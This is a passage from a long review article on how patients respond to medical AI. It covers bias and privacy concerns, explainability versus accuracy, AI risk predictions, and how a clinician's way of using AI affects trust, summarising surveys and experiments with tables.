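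Fear of bias can make patients trust AI less or more. The risk-prediction tool that underrated the needs of sicker Black patients shows that the fear can be justified, and people who have faced discrimination in health care are less likely to trust their health system with AI. But doctors can be biased too, and a patient who has met prejudice from them may have good reason to prefer a machine. Isaac, Wang and colleagues report in *To err is human* (2024) that drawing attention to bias can help overcome resistance to medical AI, presumably because people associate bias more with humans.

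### The reasons patients give

Most of the evidence on privacy and responsibility comes from interviews and questionnaires, and two reviews collect it. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines 25 interview and focus-group studies with 528 participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Australia. *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 studies from 19 countries, 35 of them quantitative. The reviews group the reasons differently, so their counts match only roughly.

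| Concern | Studies in Hou and colleagues (of 25) | Studies in Shi and colleagues (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 13 | 22 |
| Unclear responsibility | 13 (together with trust) | 27 (all ethical concerns) |
| Less contact with clinicians | 11 (all effects on the relationship) | 26 |
| Errors and technical limits | 11 | No separate count |
| Bias and unequal access | 8 (all ethics and equity) | No separate count |
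| Misconceptions about AI | No such category | 28 |

These counts measure how often a concern came up, not how strongly people felt about it or whether it changed their decisions. They also depend on what researchers asked about, such as data protection. Privacy is the clearest example of a reason that often comes up in interviews but that none of the experiments above tested.

Uniqueness neglect also comes up in interviews, though Hou and colleagues class it as a limit of the technology. In one of their studies, researchers asked patients with advanced heart failure about an algorithm that predicts survival with a heart pump. One patient doubted its accuracy because "everybody has their own risk factor". Other patients worried about the data the software had learned from. One had found serious mistakes in their medical records and distrusted any AI trained on such records. Another asked,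 "If it learns wrong, who corrects it?"

Several of these concerns stem partly from missing information. A hospital knows who can see a patient's data and why, and could tell the patient. It could also give the system's error rate, which should reassure patients if it is low and put them off if it is high. Patients worried about bias would need results for people like themselves, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. Responsibility is harder to explain. Hou and colleagues report that many institutions have no clear rules on who is liable when AI makes a mistake, so staff may be unable to tell patients.

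Telling patients about AI cannot remove every concern. If AI shortens appointments, disclosure will not give patients back the time with their doctor. To address uniqueness neglect, a clinic could explain which facts about the patient the system considers. But Study 7 suggests that merely describing care as personalised can be enough to remove the resistance. A developer could therefore use that description to raise patients' trust without making it better calibrated, even if the system ignored most of what made them different.

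The two reviews differ on how much of the resistance comes from ignorance. Shi and colleagues list misunderstanding and prejudice among the main barriers and recommend educating patients. Hou and colleagues argue in effect that most of the concerns match real risks, and that policy should reduce those risks rather than correct the patients. The 28 studies that Shi and colleagues count under this barrier only weakly support education, because the category mixes misunderstanding with fear and general resistance, which facts may not change. They drew their 40 proposed remedies from theories of behaviour and acknowledge that nobody has tested them. Judging by the interviews, patients who worry about flawed training data understand the technology quite well.

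### Whether the resistance persists

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 still find resistance, but it depends heavily on the circumstances. Guo and Chen's participants trusted the doctor more, and people in the Chinese experiment turned away from care directed mainly by AI. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people found health advice more credible from nurses than from AI, though the advice itself often mattered more than its source.

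Resistance to AI in general may be weakening. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people in areas ranging from transport to business. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI (*d* = −0.21). The gap had narrowed over two decades and was close to zero in the most recent years, especially when people judged competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so vignette experiments may overstate how much patients would resist AI in a clinic.

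That trend seems to conflict with the Ohio State poll, in which openness to AI in health care fell by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2026. But the poll is more recent and asked about AI in general rather than comparing a machine with a human at a particular task. People could become more impressed by what AI can do and still become less keen on having it used in their care.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, offer an explanation for why results vary so much. They combined 163 studies and found that people favoured AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, people favoured humans (*d* = −0.50). This fits uniqueness neglect, since most people want a doctor to treat them as individuals.

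Performance figures may affect patients more than the theory implies. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) illustrates the theory with skin cancer, where patients often prefer a doctor even though an AI has proved more accurate. But in study 3A, on skin-cancer screening, people who could see both providers' records preferred the more accurate machine. A patient who has only heard that AI is good at spotting skin cancer has much less reason to set aside the wish to be seen by a person.

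## Does it matter to patients that they cannot see how the system reaches its result?

People are more willing to use a medical algorithm when they feel they understand how it works, and a single diagram can give them that feeling. They also think they understand doctors better than they do. The main causal evidence for both claims comes from *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021), which reports five experiments with 2,699 people and a field test with online advertisements.

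### Why many systems cannot give a reason

A patient can check a risk calculator by hand, but most modern systems that read medical images are deep learning models, which put the value of every pixel through millions of multiplications and additions. Training automatically adjusts the numbers used in these calculations until the outputs match the diagnoses in past cases. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise, such as a small haemorrhage in the retina, so even an engineer who has read them all can be unable to explain why the model flagged one eye and cleared another.

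Developers can add a second method that produces an explanation afterwards. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) mentions one example, highlighting the important words in a text. Such an explanation is a simplified reconstruction of the calculation. It is faithful only if it identifies what produced the result, and it can look sensible even when it does not. A highlighted patch on a chest X-ray, for example, shows which area influenced the model's result but not what in that area influenced it. Mattioli and Pelillo warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can create misplaced confidence. Chatbots have a similar weakness because they will give reasons on request whether or not those reasons produced the answer.

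Explaining how a system works in general is much easier than explaining why it gave a particular result. A general explanation of a skin-cancer app might be that its developers trained it on photographs of moles known to be harmless or cancerous, and that it estimates how likely a new mole is to be cancerous. An explanation of one result would be that a mole scored high because of its uneven border. Cadario told Science|Business that a simple explanation of a tool's mechanics can raise patients' trust even though the algorithm itself is hard to dissect. But a general explanation may not answer the patient's question. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) observes that AI explanations mostly answer "how" questions, whereas people tend to want to know why.

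### The illusion of understanding a doctor

Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes study 1, in which Cadario and colleagues told participants that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. Participants rated how well they understood the process, wrote out how they imagined it worked, and then rated their understanding again. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for the dermatologist fell from 5.08 to 4.52, while the rating for the algorithm fell only slightly, from 3.99 to 3.83.

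People think they know how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI* suggests that people have this illusion more strongly about doctors than about AI because they project their own thinking more readily onto those who resemble them. Study 1 did not test this explanation. Doctors may not follow neat steps anyway. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* cites research in which half of the medical students relied on intuition when making a diagnosis.

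The illusion explains only part of the difference between doctor and algorithm. Participants rated their understanding of the doctor 1.09 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm before writing, and still 0.69 points higher afterwards. Writing a few sentences may not dispel the illusion completely, or people may really know more about how a doctor examines skin, since many have watched one do it.

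Studies 2A and 2B linked the illusion to people's belief that they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. Studies 3A and 3B tested whether this belief affects willingness to use a service. Only some participants saw a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm diagnoses skin cancer. One diagram showed the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to check a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Another showed an algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous ones. The table gives the average ratings, again out of 7.

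| Rating | Doctor, no diagram | Doctor, diagram | Algorithm, no diagram | Algorithm, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, one experiment | 5.31 | 5.79 | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| Willingness to use, same experiment | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.61 | 5.31 |
| Felt understanding, other experiment | 5.20 | 6.15 | 4.50 | 5.92 |
| Willingness to use, same experiment | 5.73 | 6.07 | 4.66 | 5.49 |

In one experiment, the diagram made people as willing to use the algorithm as the doctor. In the other, people who saw it felt they understood the algorithm and the doctor about equally well but were still 0.58 points less willing to use the algorithm, so something other than feeling they didn't understand it must have put them off. The design may also have exaggerated the effect. Participants who saw a diagram rated their understanding both before and after seeing it, which could have hinted at the answer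 the researchers expected.

The field test avoided that problem because the people in it did not know they were in a study. Over five days, Cadario and colleagues ran two Google search advertisements for a skin-cancer app. One said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the other said that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times. People clicked on the plain one 3.29% of the time and on the explanatory one 6.36% of the time, an odds ratio of about 2. Understanding may not explain all of this difference, since the second advertisement was also more specific and may have matched more of people's search terms. People who clicked also did not necessarily install the app or act on its result.

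All these studies measured how well people felt they understood the algorithm, not whether they could judge it. Someone who has read that an app compares shape, size and colour still does not know how many cancers it misses. The makers of a poor app could truthfully run the same advertisement. In University of Washington's *Transparency in medical AI systems is vital, UW researchers say* (2025), a researcher describes an audit of five skin-cancer apps from app stores, which frequently gave inaccurate results. The diagrams need not be accurate to make people feel they understand. A trained neural network does not usually look anything up in a library of photographs, but a picture of a library is easy to grasp and would probably raise felt understanding just as well. More detailed explanations do not necessarily solve this. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports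 that fluent explanations made lay people more likely to trust an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Cadario and colleagues wanted to increase the use of medical AI, and Cadario told Science|Business that explanation benefits developers because "it will drive adoption". Their results support that claim, but they do not show that explanation makes trust better calibrated, because none of their experiments tested whether people became more willing to use a good algorithm than a bad one.

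### Is tested accuracy enough?

If patients do not understand their doctors' reasoning either, it may be unfair to demand more of software. *Data over dialogue* (2025) cites an article by Zerilli and colleagues that asks whether people hold algorithms to a double standard of transparency. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that AI need not explain itself, since humans cannot explain their own neural processes. But Jelena Malinina of the European Consumer Organisation told the European Parliament that patients can always ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis, so the same should apply to AI. Patients can question a doctor's explanation and the doctor has to defend it, even though it may be a simplified account made up afterwards.

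The philosopher Alex London argues that accuracy should come before explanation. Medicine often relies on treatments, such as paracetamol, that work although nobody knows exactly how. London fears that a demand for explanations would lead hospitals to choose less accurate systems or delay useful ones. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view, computational reliabilism. They argue that it is reasonable to believe an opaque system's results if there is good evidence that the system is reliable, such as thorough testing and a record of success.

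Christian Herzog replies that trust also requires justification, transparency and accountability. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations to meet scientific standards by proposing a cause that researchers can test and possibly disprove. A highlighted patch on an X-ray does not meet that standard by itself. Mattioli and Pelillo, who review this dispute, side broadly with the critics and argue that explanations in medicine also serve to justify treatment and assign responsibility.

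London's view works well for retinal screening. A patient referred by the software needs to know that nearly half of such referrals could be false alarms and that a specialist will examine the eye. A list of the pixels that influenced the software would add almost nothing. If the clinic switched to a more explainable system that missed more disease, some patients would lose sight and get an explanation they could not use.

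Accuracy is reassuring only if the test measured the right thing. A drug trial usually does, because it records whether patients get better. But the risk-prediction tool that used past costs as a stand-in for medical need could have passed a test of how well it predicted costs and still disadvantaged Black patients. A general description of what the tool predicted would have been enough to raise concern, whereas explaining each patient's score would have been a slow way to discover the fault.

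Reasons for individual results matter more when the patient has relevant information that the software lacks. *What patients and caregivers want to know when consenting* reports that adolescents wanted to be able to challenge results that contradicted their own experience when tools inferred their condition from digital traces of behaviour. Suppose such a tool infers that a girl is depressed because she has been sleeping less and sending fewer messages. If she knows the reason, she can reply that she had exams and a broken phone, whereas knowing that the tool is right nine times in ten would not help her show that it is wrong about her. But if the tool actually based its result on something else, her reply will not address it, and she may wrongly think that it has.

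The same test helps with consent and shared decisions. A man deciding whether to have a biopsy after an AI flags his scan mainly needs to know how often the AI is wrong, what the biopsy involves and what could happen if he waits. Knowing why the AI flagged his scan would also help if the reason depended on something he could correct, such as an error in his medical history. If the AI relied on a pattern in the image that no doctor can describe, he would have little to discuss.

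### What people choose when they cannot have both

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put the conflict to two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, in February 2019. Each brought together 18 people, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days questioning experts and debating. They considered four situations in which an organisation had to pick one of three imaginary systems. As ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) sets out, system A was 75% accurate and fully explained its decisions, system B was 85% accurate with a partial explanation, and system C was 95% accurate with none. The 36 jurors voted as follows.

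| Decision | A: 75%, full explanation | B: 85%, partial explanation | C: 95%, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not comfortable with more decisions being fully automated. The jurors still chose accuracy over explanation in medicine. One reason they gave was that a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly. One juror said of kidney matching, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Those who preferred system B for the medical decisions thought an explanation might help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of a kidney.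 Others asked who would be responsible if an unexplained diagnosis proved fatal.

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, seem to have found the reverse. In their conjoint experiment, 1,027 Danish adults chose 12 times among three AI systems for hospitals, or none. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision carried 46.8% of the weight in their choices, explainability 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the experiment with 596 people in Singapore in 2023. Responsibility again carried the most weight, at 31.5%, followed by explainability at 27.7%, while performance carried about 9%.

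These weights depend on the options offered. In both experiments, the worst AI was as good as a doctor, and the best was "significantly better" or "much better". Neither experiment included a system that, like system A, made more mistakes than a doctor. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including one would probably have given performance more weight. They also described performance in words, and it is easier to give up "somewhat better" performance than ten correct diagnoses in every hundred.

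The Danish results are closer to the juries' than the percentages suggest. Van der Veer and colleagues described system B as equal to human experts and system C as better than them. The nearest Danish equivalents are a system that performs as well as a doctor but is less explainable, and one that performs significantly better but offers no explanation. Adding up the utilities that Ploug and colleagues report gives −0.59 for the first and −0.57 for the second, so the average Danish respondent would have been nearly indifferent between the two, whereas most jurors clearly preferred system C. The jurors saw the error rates as numbers, had five days to think, and heard from a patient waiting for a kidney. In the non-medical cases they heard from people who would use the systems rather than be subject to them, which may have widened the contrast between medicine and other fields.

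Danes cared most about getting an explanation as good as a doctor's. A system lost more than twice as much appeal when its explanation dropped from that level to a lesser one as when it dropped from the lesser explanation to none. People overestimate how well they understand doctors, so the Danes may have been comparing the AI with an ideal that real consultations do not reach.

Other surveys fit this pattern. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a conjoint survey in dermatology by Haggenmüller and colleagues, in which explainability carried 26.6% of the weight and accuracy 20.6%, a much smaller gap than in Denmark. The paper adds that 41.6% of patients would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions. Toh and colleagues also cite the hospital survey by Busch and colleagues, in which about 70% of patients preferred explainable AI even if it was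 less accurate. "Less accurate" doesn't specify the size of the loss, and people may accept a small loss but refuse one of 20 points.

In seven studies with 2,475 people, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found that participants rated explanations as more important when a decision had serious consequences or allocated something scarce, such as vaccines. Under those same conditions, they prioritized accuracy when an explanation would make the system less accurate. People surveyed only about whether explanations matter will therefore express strong support for them in medicine, where people are also least willing to accept more errors in exchange for explanations.

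Hospitals may not always have to choose between accuracy and explainability. The ICO notes that some experts consider the conflict artificial, and van der Veer and colleagues point out that simple models sometimes perform as well as complex ones. *The Allure of Simplicity* argues for building models that people can understand rather than explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such models are easier to build from a few measurements, as in a risk calculator, than from the pixels of a scan. Before asking patients to accept an unexplained result for the sake of accuracy, developers should therefore be able to show that they tried a simpler model and that it did worse.

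## Do patients react differently when the system predicts a disease they may never get?

Unlike most people who receive a diagnosis, someone who receives a prediction may feel well and have just had a reassuring result. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers invited women to join a trial of extra MRI scans if their mammograms had shown no cancer but an AI had scored their images in the top 6.9%.

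A patient who stays well learns little about whether such a forecast was right, and even less if she takes a preventive drug, because the drug may have prevented the disease. Researchers can find errors only by following a whole group. In *Effect of Using Personalized Estimates of Diabetes Risk During Primary Care Visits*, Olchanski, Skiro and colleagues (2026) studied a model that estimates the three-year risk of diabetes in people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but below the diabetic level. In a comparison group whose doctors did not have the tool, the average predicted risk was 35%, but only 27.6% developed diabetes. The model's developers have since corrected it.

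### What "the AI flagged you" leaves out

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will fall ill within five years. It flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950.

| | Fall ill | Stay well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the flagged patients (40 of 135) fall ill. Flagged patients are six times as likely to fall ill as the average patient, but most stay well. About 1% of unflagged patients fall ill.

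A patient told only "the AI flagged you" has none of these figures. She cannot tell whether her risk is 30% or 90%, how it compares with other people's, how many years the forecast covers or whether treatment would lower it. Even if she heard that the tool performs well, she could not work out her risk. This tool catches 80% of the people who will fall ill and correctly clears 90% of the rest. But in a clinic where only 10 of every 1,000 patients fall ill, the same rates would produce 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so a flagged patient's risk would be about 7%.

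Even the 30% is an average across 135 people who differ from one another. *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine* points out that these models learn from many people's data, so a forecast that works well for a population can be very uncertain for an individual.

### A doctor alone, with a calculator or with AI

In *Attitudes toward AI-generated risk prediction in patients with early breast cancer*, a European survey, over 85% of patients felt positive about having AI predict their risk of common chronic diseases. Their answers don't show whether they would trust the AI's forecast as much as one from another source.

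In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) directly compared responses to recommendations from different sources. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 1,185 US adults from an opt-in online panel. Each participant read six scenarios, each about a different condition. Two recommendations came from a doctor alone, two from a doctor using a risk calculator and two from a doctor using AI. The researchers randomly matched sources to conditions. Participants said how likely they would be to take the recommended step and whether they trusted the source to recommend it.

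| Source | Trust: odds ratio (95% interval) | Trust: example | Acting: odds ratio (95% interval) | Acting: example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 1.35 (1.13–1.61) | 90% | 0.88 (0.75–1.04) | 87% |
| Doctor with calculator | 1 (comparison) | 86% | 1 (comparison) | 89% |
| Doctor with AI | 0.59 (0.50–0.69) | 79% | 0.84 (0.72–0.99) | 87% |

The example columns convert the odds ratios into percentages for a white man of the baby-boom generation who read the sepsis scenario and had average scores on the other measures. The percentages leave out neutral and undecided answers. AI clearly lowered trust, but about four in five such men would still trust a doctor who used it. Their willingness to act hardly varied.

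The paper is inconsistent about these intentions. Its results section reports that people were less likely to act on advice from a doctor with AI than from a doctor with a calculator, but its discussion says AI "did not change" their likelihood of acting. The figures narrowly support the first statement, because the interval nearly reaches 1. The second is reasonable only if AI is compared with a doctor alone, since 0.84 and 0.88 are almost the same. The calculator may have made people slightly more likely to act, while adding AI to a doctor's judgement made little difference.

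The loss of trust is harder to interpret because of how the survey introduced the tools. Participants first read that risk calculators' predictions are easy to explain because they use simple maths, and that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used to make a prediction". Neither definition mentioned accuracy. The study therefore partly tests the effect of that description of AI. The description could well have reduced trust, since the 3,030 people surveyed in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) strongly disapproved of systems whose results nobody can trace. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions probably influenced the results. Repeating the survey without the description would show how much it affected trust in AI.

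When the researchers asked about concerns with AI, only 21 of 1,172 people brought up transparency themselves, while 103 expressed trust or distrust in general terms. The researchers gave each comment only one label, so these counts may miss some people who had both in mind. The comments also suggest that concern about uniqueness neglect is not limited to AI. The need for personal treatment came up in 37 comments about risk calculators and 25 about AI. One person wrote of calculators that "everyone is different".

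At the end, participants chose the source they preferred for each condition. Although they had trusted a doctor alone most, the largest group (46% to 54%) preferred a doctor with a calculator for five of the six conditions. Only about a fifth preferred a doctor with AI. People can trust a doctor's judgement and still want the doctor to check it against data. Rossi and colleagues suggest that patients want doctors to use such tools but are wary of anything labelled AI, though they say this needs further research.

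### Differences between diseases

The medical condition affected people's answers more than the source did. The table compares each scenario with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) is a common cause of lung infections.

| Condition | Recommended step | Odds ratio for trust | Odds ratio for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Treat a loved one in intensive care who shows warning signs | 1 | 1 |
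| Lung cancer | Have a biopsy after an X-ray shows possible cancer | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| Colon cancer | Have a colonoscopy because of high personal risk | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| RSV | Have a vaccine because of above-average risk | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Heart failure | Go home from the emergency room because of low predicted risk | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Depression | Have a psychiatric evaluation because of risk factors | 0.44 | 0.29 |

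Chance could explain the RSV figure for trust and both cancer figures for acting, but not the low figures for depression and heart failure. These ratios pool all three sources, so they do not show that people distrust AI more in depression than in cancer. The preferences are better evidence on that point, and the share who preferred AI ranged only from 18% to 21% across the six conditions. Depression was the only condition for which people did not favor a doctor with a calculator, with 40% choosing that option and 42% choosing a doctor alone. People seem to have wanted less help from a formula for mental health.

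The scenarios differed in more than the disease. In the sepsis case, participants were deciding for someone else who was already in intensive care. In the heart failure case, following the advice meant leaving hospital, and a wrong forecast could leave a serious problem untreated. Earlier experiments found that people were less willing to follow AI when it gave good news, and the heart failure result is consistent with people being similarly cautious about good news from doctors.

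The two cancer scenarios come closest to comparing a diagnosis with a prediction, because one started from a suspicious X-ray and the other from a high personal risk. Trust was about equally high in both, which suggests that people do not automatically trust a prediction less than a diagnosis. The comparison is rough because a lung biopsy differs greatly from a colonoscopy, which many people have as routine screening.

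### Seeing the score before anyone explains it

Patients in the United States may see a risk score before a clinician has mentioned it. To comply with the 21st Century Cures Act, health care organisations post test results in patients' online records as soon as they are final, according to the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Organisations may delay a result only in a few cases, such as when withholding it would substantially reduce a risk of harm. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) warn in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* that the law could also let patients see an AI prediction before discussing it with their care team.

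Many patients already view other test results before discussing them with a clinician. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, a national survey, found that 58% had done so. Only about two-thirds said they had understood what they saw at that stage.

Risk scores may worry patients more than early access to laboratory results, which upsets few people. Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*, surveyed 13,898 patients of a Tennessee medical centre who had recently viewed results online. Afterwards 4.6% felt more worried, and 88.3% planned to look immediately next time. Increased worry was more common after tests that could reveal cancer (odds ratio 1.55). Patients usually know that they have had a blood test, so the result ends a wait, whereas a risk score can come from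 a model they did not know was running and can leave them uncertain for years.

Risk scores are also hard to interpret without help. Benda and colleagues showed 18 patients a tool that predicts depression after childbirth and recommends a mental health referral when the risk exceeds 30%. Patients struggled to understand what the percentages meant in practice and why the tool recommended action at that point. One imagined someone mistaking a score of 100 for a pass mark. Some wanted to see the score online first so they had time to think, while others wanted a clinician to explain it in person.

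In *Testing a Novel Design Framework for Patient-Facing Machine Learning–Based Predictions*, Reading Turchioe, Bang and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype phone app with 20 people who had implanted heart devices. The app displayed simulated values of an index that warns of worsening heart failure. Depending on the example, 80% to 85% correctly explained the index, but only 60% to 85% understood the threshold at which doctors should be concerned. In one example, the index rose above a threshold of 16, and the threshold then fell to 6. The designers intended the lower threshold as a cautious test of recovery, but to patients it seemed to have changed for no reason.

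Some patients fear what other people will do with a score, even if they never fall ill. Patients told Benda and colleagues that a high predicted risk of depression might get child protective services involved. In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, a study of an aggressive brain cancer, one patient worried that insurers might use the data to set prices. For *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 62 patients, 13 of whom feared that a flag could lead to coercive or inappropriate treatment or legal trouble. Some had already been through involuntary hospital stays or police checks at home. Firm rules on who may see a score and act on it could ease these fears, but explaining the model better would do little.

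### Whether a forecast changes what people do

*Risky business* (Walsh, McKillop and colleagues, 2021) found only ten studies on communicating the results of predictive models to patients. There is still little evidence about how patients behave, and what they say they would do is a poor substitute for it. When the heart app displayed a significant change, 80% of the 20 participants said they would call their doctor. In the diabetes study by Olchanski and colleagues, real patients with a forecast did much less, although the step they had to take was more demanding. Of 487 people whose doctors referred them to a year-long lifestyle programme, 25% called to ask about it and 13% enrolled.

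The diabetes forecast changed the doctors' behaviour far more. The model uses 11 facts from the patient's record, so it resembles a risk calculator more than an AI that reads images. Before the clinics introduced it, doctors formally referred none of their patients with prediabetes to the programme and prescribed the drug metformin to fewer than 5%. Afterwards, 74% of patients in the highest-risk quarter received a referral or a prescription, compared with 8% in the lowest-risk quarter. The share of doctors who felt confident that they could estimate a patient's risk rose from 42% to 93%. Among patients it rose only from 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

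Over three years, 19.5% of patients in these clinics developed diabetes, compared with 27.6% of similar patients elsewhere in the same health system. Olchanski and colleagues matched the two groups statistically but did not assign patients at random. The clinics had also trained their staff and reorganised appointments around prediabetes, and fewer of their patients lived in low-income areas. The forecast may have helped, but the study cannot isolate its effect.

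A randomised trial in Berlin found no effect from making a forecast available to doctors. Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, studied 76 people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, doctors could view an AI estimate of the risk that the kidney would fail within a year. Over 12 months, 39% of these patients and 40% of the others recalled discussing what treatment they could have if the kidney failed. The groups also did not differ significantly in distress or in how they rated their relationship with the doctor. But all but one of the doctors who answered a later survey said they had used the tool in 30% of visits or fewer. Many patients probably never heard a forecast, so the trial is weak evidence of how patients react to one.

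Results were better when patients received a prediction as part of help with a choice they already faced. In *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 129 people considering a knee replacement to an AI-enabled decision aid or to education alone. Those with the aid made better-quality decisions, shared the decision-making more with their doctors and were more satisfied. The prediction may not explain all of the improvement. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, a later trial, describes an aid of this kind that also includes questions about what matters to the patient, which could improve a decision without any forecast. These patients also already had a painful knee, so the prediction was about the results of surgery rather than a disease they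 might never get.

The suicide-risk study by Yarborough and colleagues is unusual because it covers people whom a model had flagged in ordinary care. At two of the three health systems studied, a model identified the patients at highest risk, and a clinician or case manager then asked them about suicide. Most of those interviewed found the conversation acceptable, and none said it had damaged the relationship. But staff had deliberately not mentioned the model, and patients were usually unaware that it had flagged them. The interviews therefore don't show how patients would have felt if they had been told that a model had prompted the questions.

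## What happens when patients do not know how the clinician uses the system?

Patients who hear only that their doctor used AI have to guess whether the software highlighted features of a scan (*descriptive* support) or suggested a diagnosis (*diagnostic* support), and whether the doctor looked at its output alongside the scan (*concurrent* use) or after reaching a conclusion without it (*sequential* use). They also have to guess whether the doctor's conclusion matched the software's output and, if not, which one determined the final decision.

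The risks depend on what the software does and when the doctor sees its output. If it highlights the wrong part of a scan, the doctor still has to work out the diagnosis and may notice that something doesn't fit. If it suggests the wrong diagnosis, a doctor who has not yet formed a view may simply adopt it. A doctor who forms a view first can compare the suggestion with it, but may need more time.

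### How the division of work affects trust

In their two German experiments, Schaffernak and colleagues varied the type of AI support and its timing. The four eye consultations were screening for diabetic retinopathy, an emergency with a detached retina, a glaucoma follow-up and a risk prediction based on retinal images. The first experiment compared a doctor who used no AI with doctors who used descriptive or diagnostic support concurrently. The second added sequential use, in which the doctor gave an initial assessment before looking at the AI's output. The table shows average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale.

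| How the doctor worked | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Willingness to follow advice, first | Willingness to follow advice, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive AI, concurrent | 5.37 | 5.51 | 5.62 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive AI, sequential | Not tested | 5.54 | Not tested | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic AI, concurrent | 5.00 | 4.87 | 5.42 | 5.38 |
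| Diagnostic AI, sequential | Not tested | 5.35 | Not tested | 5.67 |

In the first experiment, people trusted decisions made with diagnostic support less than decisions made with descriptive support or no AI. They also thought the doctor was more likely to overlook their unique circumstances. Descriptive support did not differ significantly from no AI. In the second experiment, the gap between the two types of support was larger when the doctor used the AI while making a judgment (0.64 points) than when the doctor judged first (0.19 points, no longer statistically significant). The pattern was similar in all four consultations, so people did not seem to mind diagnostic support more when the AI predicted a disease than when it looked for one.

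Patients can therefore trust a doctor who uses AI more or less than one who does not, depending on how they think the doctor used it. Neither experiment included a doctor who said only "I used AI", so we don't know what kind of use patients would assume. If they imagine the doctor reading a diagnosis off a screen, a careful doctor could lose trust by not explaining more.

Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust. In the first experiment, it did not differ significantly between the groups. In the second, people were less willing to follow the advice of a doctor who used diagnostic AI concurrently than that of one who used descriptive AI, but not significantly less willing than when the doctor used no AI. Every consultation ended with a worrying finding and advice to act on it, and people may follow such advice to be safe even if they doubt how the doctor reached the finding.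 The results might have been different if the doctor had said no action was needed.

Participants' written answers suggest why timing mattered. Many feared that a wrong output would sway the doctor. One imagined a stressed doctor passing on the AI's recommendation just to get through the day's work, and another wrote that "people rely on AI very quickly". After the first experiment, some participants suggested, without being asked, that the doctor should record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the second experiment tested that idea. Others did not want the AI involved in the diagnosis at all because they doubted it could account for an individual case.

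A doctor who makes a diagnosis before consulting the AI can reassure patients by doing so only if they know about it. One participant was comfortable with the AI "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". The researchers excluded 108 of the 850 respondents in the second experiment for wrongly answering whether the doctor had judged first, but including everyone who had failed such checks left the results largely unchanged.

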